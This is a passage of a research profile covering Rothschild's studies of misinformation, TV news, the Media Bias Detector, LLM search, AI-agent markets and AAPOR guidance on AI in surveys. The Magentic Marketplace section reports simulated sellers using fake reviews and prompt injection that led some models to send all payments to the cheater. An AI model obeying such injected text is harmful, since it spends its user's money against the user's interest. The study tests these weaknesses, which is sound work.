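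Rothschild is partly right that the two sides are talking past each other, but they also disagree on substance. Misinformation could damage an election without persuading the typical voter, if a small group acts on it or if politicians repeat it on television. Low average exposure to a list of websites does not rule out either. Budak and colleagues recognise both dangers and criticise politicians and the mainstream press for spreading false claims to much larger audiences. They also limit their conclusions mostly to the United States and Western Europe, and expect exposure to be higher elsewhere, partly because platforms moderate less there. In 2020, Facebook devoted only 13 percent of the hours it spent combating misleading content to countries outside the United States.

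Undark also asked whether a Microsoft employee might have an interest in playing down technology's harms. Rothschild replied that his four co-authors were academics, that the journal's review had lasted from October 2021 to April 2024, and that Microsoft Research does not vet its researchers' publications.

He says little in these works about misinformation made with AI. The *Nature* article mentions a study that found 31 deepfake videos on YouTube with more than 500,000 views each, and treats this as another number that sounds large but is small for a platform of YouTube's size. In the Undark interview, he said that short videos had changed social media and that researchers should keep monitoring it, but did not discuss AI-made content. If demand matters more than supply, as the *Nature* article argues, making fakes easier to produce should matter less than one might expect. But most of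 the article's exposure figures come from 2016 to 2021, before AI image and text generators were in wide use.

### PennMap and television news

The University of Pennsylvania's Penn Media Accountability Project (PennMap) looks for biased and misleading content on television, radio, social media and the web. It is an attempt to measure mainstream news, which researchers need to do if most news consumption is mainstream. Wharton Newsroom (2021) announced the project's expansion with a gift from the property investor Richard Mack, and named Watts as the project's leader. Rothschild lists himself as having been a principal investigator since 2021.

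In *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken et al., 2023), Rothschild, Watts and their colleagues examined whether Americans still get roughly the same news from television. They used transcripts of 328,432 episodes from ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox News and MSNBC between December 2012 and October 2022. They split these into segments of up to 150 words and compared how much airtime each station gave to 24 topics.

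They then compared the language that stations used on the same topic. They measured the chance that a listener could identify the station from a single phrase of one or two words, where 0.5 means a guess. Small differences matter because a broadcast contains many phrases. In earlier research on speeches in Congress, 0.52 meant that a listener had a 54 percent chance of naming the speaker's party after a minute, and 0.54 meant a 73 percent chance.

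The three broadcast networks covered similar topics in similar language throughout. The cable stations moved away from them by about as much as the parties in Congress had moved apart in that example. Fox News also moved away from CNN and MSNBC, which became more alike. During Joe Biden's presidency, Fox gave immigration about three times as much airtime as the next station. Cable's hard news programmes contributed more to the gap with broadcast than its talk shows did, although the talk shows had the most extreme language.

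In a separate panel of about 115,000 people, broadcast news still had an audience about 50 percent larger than cable's in 2022. But the share of television viewers who watched less than half an hour of news a month had risen from 27 percent in 2016 to 53 percent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not tell where these people now got their information, if they got any. The panel also left out people who had dropped cable and satellite for streaming. The 2020 study's figure of 54 minutes a day may therefore be out of date, though television has kept its lead. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent study of about 55,000 Americans who still spent more time on television news than on news on the web or YouTube.

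### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector is a public website that applies the same approach to online news. PennMap's team launched it in June 2024, and Watts wanted it running before that year's presidential election, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *The Media Bias Detector*. Five times a day, the system records the homepages of major news publishers, ten at first and 21 since May 2025. It ranks the articles by position, headline size and pictures, and sends the top 20 to a large language model (LLM).

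The LLM, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o, assigns each article a topic and scores its tone and political lean from −5 to +5. The lean scale runs from support for Democratic views to support for Republican ones. The LLM explains each score before giving it, which tends to improve the answer and lets people check the reasoning. It also labels every sentence as fact, opinion, quotation or something else, and records which party the sentence mentions. The "fact" label means only that a sentence has the form of a factual claim.

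Users can compare these scores across publishers or over time. The team does not call any of the scores bias, because that would require an agreed view of what unbiased coverage looks like. The system cannot detect when an article misleads by presenting a weak case and a strong one as equally strong.

People check about 150 topic labels a day, and in June 2025 they accepted 86.5 percent of them. Three doctoral students in communication also reviewed the model's analysis of 50 articles, and agreed or somewhat agreed with it 86 percent of the time on lean and 93 percent on tone. However, they saw the model's answer before giving their own, which may have influenced them, as Haider and colleagues admit. The team argues that several labels are often reasonable, and that users need a reasonable one. That is fair for a public website, but researchers who want to use the scores as data need independent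 ratings. Yuxuan Zhang, a data scientist at Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, says that GPT-4's labels correlated very highly with human ones.

The system collected more than 150,000 articles in 2024. Over 8,000 covered the presidential horse race, compared with about 3,000 on all policy topics, so the pattern that Watts and Rothschild had found at one newspaper in 2016 held across ten publishers. Headlines leaned slightly more Republican than the articles below them. Political articles leaned slightly Democratic but had neutral headlines, while business articles were neutral but had Republican-leaning headlines. Headlines may be too short to show much lean, which would explain the difference in political coverage but not in business coverage.

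Haider and colleagues also report that publishers attack the other side more than they defend their own. Their evidence is that Republican-leaning outlets mention Democrats more and Democratic-leaning outlets mention Republicans more, but a mention is not necessarily an attack. Dutta and colleagues, who include Watts but not Rothschild, used an LLM to measure praise and criticism separately in 408,464 television news episodes. The pattern held for CNN and MSNBC, which criticised Republican views more than they supported Democratic ones, but not for Fox News, which supported Republican views more than it criticised Democratic ones.

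Rothschild says in his CV that the team's dashboards "shifted key stakeholders' understanding" of the news, but he doesn't name the stakeholders. The published user research reports more modest results. For *Media Bias Detector* (2025), Wang, Haider and colleagues interviewed 13 experts and surveyed 150 news consumers. Many of the consumers said they had learned something new, and they generally trusted the AI more than the experts did. Both groups wanted people to oversee the AI.

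### Candidates on TikTok

Rothschild has also worked without Watts on political messages that bypass newsrooms. For *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok*, Tomkins, Ge and Rothschild (2025) set up about 200 automated accounts that browsed TikTok for half an hour twice a day during the 2024 presidential campaign. They analysed the 518 posts from the Harris and Trump campaigns that TikTok showed these accounts, and compared them with a 2022 survey of about 1,000 Americans.

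On average, 34 percent of a campaign's posts mentioned a social group, 25 percent mentioned an issue and 55 percent mentioned neither. Yet in the survey, people's positions on issues predicted their party better than their social identities did. Trump attacked Harris more than she attacked him, and favoured groups and issues that set Republicans apart from Democrats. Harris more often addressed the groups and issues that were common or important among Democrats.

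These figures describe what an ordinary user might have seen, not everything the campaigns made. The accounts came across only about a third of the campaigns' posts, and those were much more popular than the rest. *TikToking To Voters?* (2026), a study by other researchers of 680 videos from the two campaigns, also found little discussion of policy, with Trump more likely to discuss it than Harris.

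## AI agents, markets and surveys, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, four researchers at Microsoft Research New York tested how people's decisions change when an LLM gives them a single answer, which may be wrong, instead of a search engine's list of links. They posted the results that July as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), and a revised version appeared two years later.

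In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a city delivery service and choosing between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Each participant made five such choices, using either a conventional search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, then the most advanced OpenAI model available to outside programmers.

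| Average result | Search engine | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct, fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The team picked the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, mixing up the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats down. Of the 51 people with the LLM tool, 30 asked only one question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle. The 11 people who asked at least four questions all chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer went back to check it, and the LLM group rated its results just as reliable as the other group rated its own.

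The 47 percent therefore reflects what people do when the model is wrong, which is mostly to believe it, rather than how often LLM search misleads them. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old and newer models make fewer such mistakes, but people may check a model's answers even less often if mistakes are rare.

A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested a remedy. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50 percent or less. On the difficult choice, 26 percent of people who saw no highlights were correct, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red highlights and 58 percent of those who also saw green ones for high confidence. The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. However, the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on that choice, so asking again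 was bound to help. A real model might repeat its mistake, or make it with high confidence.

### The agentic economy

In this experiment, the AI only gave advice. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, May 2025) considers what would happen if AI agents also did the buying and selling. The argument starts from the effort of communicating. Someone who wants a new tax preparer has to explain her finances again, so she may stay with one who charges more. Businesses use online forms and voicemail menus to lower their own costs, but these often pass the work to the customer.

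LLMs can lower the cost for both sides because they handle ordinary language. The ten Microsoft researchers imagine that every consumer has an assistant agent that knows her preferences and personal details, and every business has service agents that answer questions and make offers. When the researchers wrote, few agents could deal with each other. Amazon's Rufus worked only inside Amazon's shop. More general agents could shop elsewhere, but only by clicking through websites built for people, and they could ask only for what a web form allowed. A caterer willing to cook almost anything may still have only a basic contact form, but the customer's agent and the caterer's agent could work out the details in conversation.

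If such conversations became easy, people would need platforms such as Amazon and Expedia less. These platforms match buyers and sellers partly by making both use a standard format. They could still vet sellers and settle disputes, but they would earn less because customers could leave more easily.

This depends on who decides which agents may interact. In a walled garden, a platform decides, as an app store decides which apps to admit, whereas in a web of agents any agent may deal with any other. Meta had already launched service agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram that only users of its platforms could reach.

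Businesses now pay for attention through advertising because people have time to consider only a few products. Rothschild and his co-authors argue that an assistant agent could consider millions, which would make attention less scarce and honest feedback about what people like more valuable. They call this a shift from an "attention economy" to a "preference economy", in which businesses compete for early customers whose feedback improves their products. They also expect agents to make many tiny payments. For example, a newspaper's agent might sell a reader only the parts of a story she does not already know.

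The paper offers no data or formal model. Its prediction about advertising also has a large exception, because its authors think paid placement is very likely wherever a platform or a dominant search service ranks the agents. Businesses would then pay for a place in an algorithm's ranking, much as they now pay for a place on a person's screen.

Rothschild developed the argument in a comment for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*. He was responding to *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by other economists about markets with AI agents. He divides the disruption into three stages. In the first, people use AI for single tasks within their existing routines. For example, a shopper has an agent research a product but buys it herself. In the second, people spend their own time differently, so a salesperson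 whose agent sorts email can see more clients. In the third, people rebuild the whole routine around agents.

The other economists expect agents to spread first in high-stakes transactions, where many people already hire a human agent. Rothschild finds this convincing for the first two stages. He thinks the gains in the third stage may come from huge numbers of sales worth less than a cent each, which no person would bother to make.

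He also objects that researchers often compare AI agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal rather than with the people the agents would help or replace. A shopper who does not know what she wants will instruct an agent badly, but she would also shop badly on her own. The search experiment meets this standard because it compared two groups of real people, but the largest study of AI markets he has worked on does not meet it.

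### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which LLM agents do all the buying and selling. Rothschild is one of 24 authors and is not among the core contributors. In the larger version, 100 assistant agents order from Mexican restaurants or hire building contractors, with 300 service agents to choose from. They search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay with simulated money. The team scored each purchase by what the customer gained:

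U = V × F − P

V is the value of the order to the customer, which the team set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing, and P is the price. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 and gets everything she asked for gains $40 − $18 = $22. If she asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, she loses $18.

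When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 came close to the highest possible total. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models did less well but still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. No human shoppers took part, so the study cannot show whether people would do better or worse than their agents.

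As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more, without any benefit. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists bring in more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first.

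The team also let some businesses cheat. These businesses invented awards and customer reviews, spread fears about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or used prompt injection (hiding text in a business description that the model may treat as an instruction). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the cheating business after a prompt injection, and fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

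The best-known result is that agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10 to 30-fold advantage for responding first, though the advantage was 4.5-fold in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60 percent against 13.3 percent). They warn that businesses could gain more from faster replies than from better products.

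The pattern is consistent across models, but its size is uncertain. The rates in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the study, are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 purchases. With so few, one more purchase from the slowest business could halve the ratio. The rates also do not show how much customers lost. A companion test of whether agents favoured the top of a list used three identical businesses, so a customer lost nothing if the agent chose the first.

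### What changed in 2026

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a May 2026 follow-up that does not list Rothschild as an author, tested newer models as buyers bargaining with a single seller. It scores each deal by the share of the available gain that goes to the user. If the seller would accept $60 and the user would pay up to $100, a price of $70 scores 0.75 and a price of $100 scores zero.

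GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal but scored close to zero. In about 90 percent of cases they took sensible bargaining steps, such as making counter-offers, but still got a poor price. The older GPT-4.1 hardly tried to bargain. Telling GPT-5.4 to fight for its user raised its score by only 0.12. Because the test had only one seller, it cannot show whether newer models still accept the first of several offers.

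Bansal and colleagues had suggested that the first-offer bias might be a deep limitation of language models. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a trading session drew later offers towards it, even from traders on the other side of the market. In sample negotiations from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent settled early on one buyer. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the agent held out for its list price with all three buyers for three rounds before choosing one. This suggests that developers can train away at least some of the bias.

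Bansal and colleagues also left out learning over time. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents, running on models such as GPT-5.5, trade for 30 days. Rothschild's team also plans a new version of its own market, according to his CV.

Payment systems for agents have developed separately. In 2025 Google announced a protocol for payments by agents, with more than 60 partners including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses cryptographically signed "mandates", which can help prove that a user authorised a purchase but don't make the agent compare offers first.

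### Open markets and Microsoft's interest

Rothschild argues in the NBER comment that an open market would spread the gains more fairly and encourage innovation. Platforms that restrict which agents can talk to each other can keep switching difficult and hold on to their market power. He concedes that walled gardens persist because they are less risky for their users.

*The Agentic Economy* acknowledges the advantages of platforms in more detail. A platform can remove fraudulent agents, help users find good ones and insure them against mistakes. An open web of agents would need companies and governments to agree on standards, and some other way to establish trust. Results from the simulated market also support the case for platforms. Agents did best when the choice had already been narrowed to three good matches, and dishonest sellers easily exploited several models.

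The simulation did not compare open and closed markets, though. Any agent could contact any other, but all used one central system for search and payment. No platform charged fees or favoured its own products, the abuses Rothschild expects from walled gardens, so his prediction about market power remains untested.

Economists also disagree about whose agents people will use. According to Rothschild, *The Coasean Singularity?* distinguishes agents that consumers bring with them from "bowling shoe" agents, which a business lends to its customers. He expects consumers to end up with their own, because a business's agent serves the business. But he and the other economists agree that many businesses already try to block agents that browse their websites as a person would. A business that can refuse a customer's agent may be able to insist on its own, so consumers may not get the arrangement that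 is better for them.

Rothschild and his co-authors compare the present to the late 1990s, when the open web was replacing the early internet portals and few people foresaw that platforms would come to dominate it. The web's open standards did not prevent that, which is another reason to doubt that open standards for agents will keep platforms from dominating.

Microsoft has a stake in whether the market for AI agents is open or closed. *The Agentic Economy* names Microsoft Copilot, along with Apple, Google and Meta products, among the assistants whose owners are well placed to build walled gardens, and cites Microsoft's AutoGen as a framework for connecting agents. Microsoft could profit from a closed market built around Copilot, or from an open one that weakened rivals with larger consumer platforms, so its interest does not clearly favour either. All ten authors worked at Microsoft, and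 the paper does not discuss this conflict of interest.

Rothschild describes his agenda as designing the economic systems of the AI era and calls AI "a market design problem". He says he uses research to guide product direction at Microsoft and briefs senior leaders on AI deployment and platform strategy.

### AI in survey research

Rothschild has also returned to polling, where AI can now write, ask and even answer the questions. In July 2025, Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues warned in *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research* that AI could split the profession, as telephone, internet and opt-in surveys each had. They wanted researchers to agree on standards early. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), several speakers had refused to reveal how they prompted their models, saying the method was proprietary.

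AAPOR then commissioned a task force co-chaired by Rothschild and Jenny Marlar of Gallup. Its 13 members included Sunshine Hillygus, Rothschild's former PhD adviser. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (May 2026), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues ranked AI's roles by the risk they pose to research quality.

| Role | What the AI does | Risk | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Runs several stages of a survey | Very high | Low |
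| Data collection | Asks the questions, or answers them | High | Medium |
| Analyst | Transcribes, cleans, codes or models the answers | High | High |
| Briefer | Summarises the findings | Manageable | Medium |
| Colleague | Helps to write, edit and translate questions | Manageable | High |

The ranking depends largely on whether people can inspect the result. Anyone can read a questionnaire that an AI helped write, but nobody can review thousands of conversations between an AI interviewer and its respondents. The risk also rises with the AI's freedom, from low for an interviewer that only switches between text and speech to high for one that invents its own questions. The task force worries about AI as an analyst because researchers have adopted it quickly and with little scrutiny. Rothschild's Media Bias Detector uses an LLM as an analyst.

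The task force considers generating synthetic responses the riskiest of the core tasks. These are survey answers that a model generates in place of a person, and some companies now sell whole "samples" of them. The first objection, one of principle, is that a model can only estimate what people might say, while a poll records what they do say.

The other objections are about accuracy. Synthetic answers tend to vary too little, and several studies found that they lean left. They can also match the average answer to each question but get the relationships between answers wrong. For example, if the same half of a population supports both a tax cut and a spending cut, a model could correctly report 50 percent support for each but assign the answers independently, so that only 25 percent of its synthetic people support both.

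Synthetic responses are most tempting for groups that are expensive to survey, but models probably imitate these groups worst. MRP, which Rothschild used in the Xbox study, also estimates opinion in groups with few respondents, but it starts from real answers, and other researchers can examine its assumptions. The task force accepts synthetic responses for testing a questionnaire before real people see it.

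The evidence is less settled than this list suggests. Some studies found that synthetic answers resembled human ones fairly closely, and models did better when researchers gave them a long interview with each person instead of a few demographic facts. One study that found a left-wing bias in Germany used GPT-3.5, an older model. The 2025 paper relied partly on asking GPT-3.5 what survey material it had learned from, though a model's account of its own training is poor evidence. The task force warns that results could change quickly as models improve. Better models would weaken the objections about accuracy but not the objection of principle.

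The task force's main practical proposal is a set of required disclosures. Researchers who use AI as an interviewer, respondent or analyst would have to state:

- which tasks the AI performed, with a short description in plain language;
- whether people checked its work, and how;
- how many human beings answered the survey;
- which data, if any, are synthetic.

The proposed rules would bar calling AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey". They would generally not require disclosure when AI is used to draft questions or reports, because readers can judge the product for themselves. When the report came out, AAPOR's members had not yet voted on adding these rules to the association's code.

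The rules are easy enough for a busy pollster to follow, but that also makes them weak. They do not specify how much checking is enough, so a researcher who read ten of a thousand transcripts could comply by saying so. They also do not require researchers to name the model or publish the prompts, although the task force stresses that both can change the results. The task force includes those details in a second, voluntary list, which it urges journals to make compulsory.

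In an appendix on the wider risks of AI, the task force warns that detailed data on behaviour lets businesses charge different customers different prices and exploit their biases. This bears on Rothschild's argument for agent markets, because an assistant agent that explains its user's preferences to every seller could supply such data. *The Agentic Economy* does not discuss this problem.

The appendix also has a short passage on model misalignment, which the task force defines as a system behaving in ways that depart from the values, intentions or welfare of its designers or users. Developers usually train a system to maximise a narrow objective, and it may do so in ways they did not intend, with results from minor inefficiency to serious harm to society. People might be unable to predict or control a much more advanced system, and a few people who controlled one could gain unprecedented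 power. The passage cites *AI 2027*, a speculative forecast that covers cybersecurity and biological threats among other dangers. The task force calls such scenarios uncertain but says they show why governance, oversight and alignment research matter for today's AI too. The 13-member group's position is not necessarily Rothschild's own.

His other AI papers are about whether people rely too much on AI answers, whether agents get their users a good deal, who will control the markets where agents trade, and how AI should change surveys. He uses "alignment" in an economist's sense, to mean that an agent should serve the person it acts for. These papers do not cover how to control systems more capable than people, or how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe.
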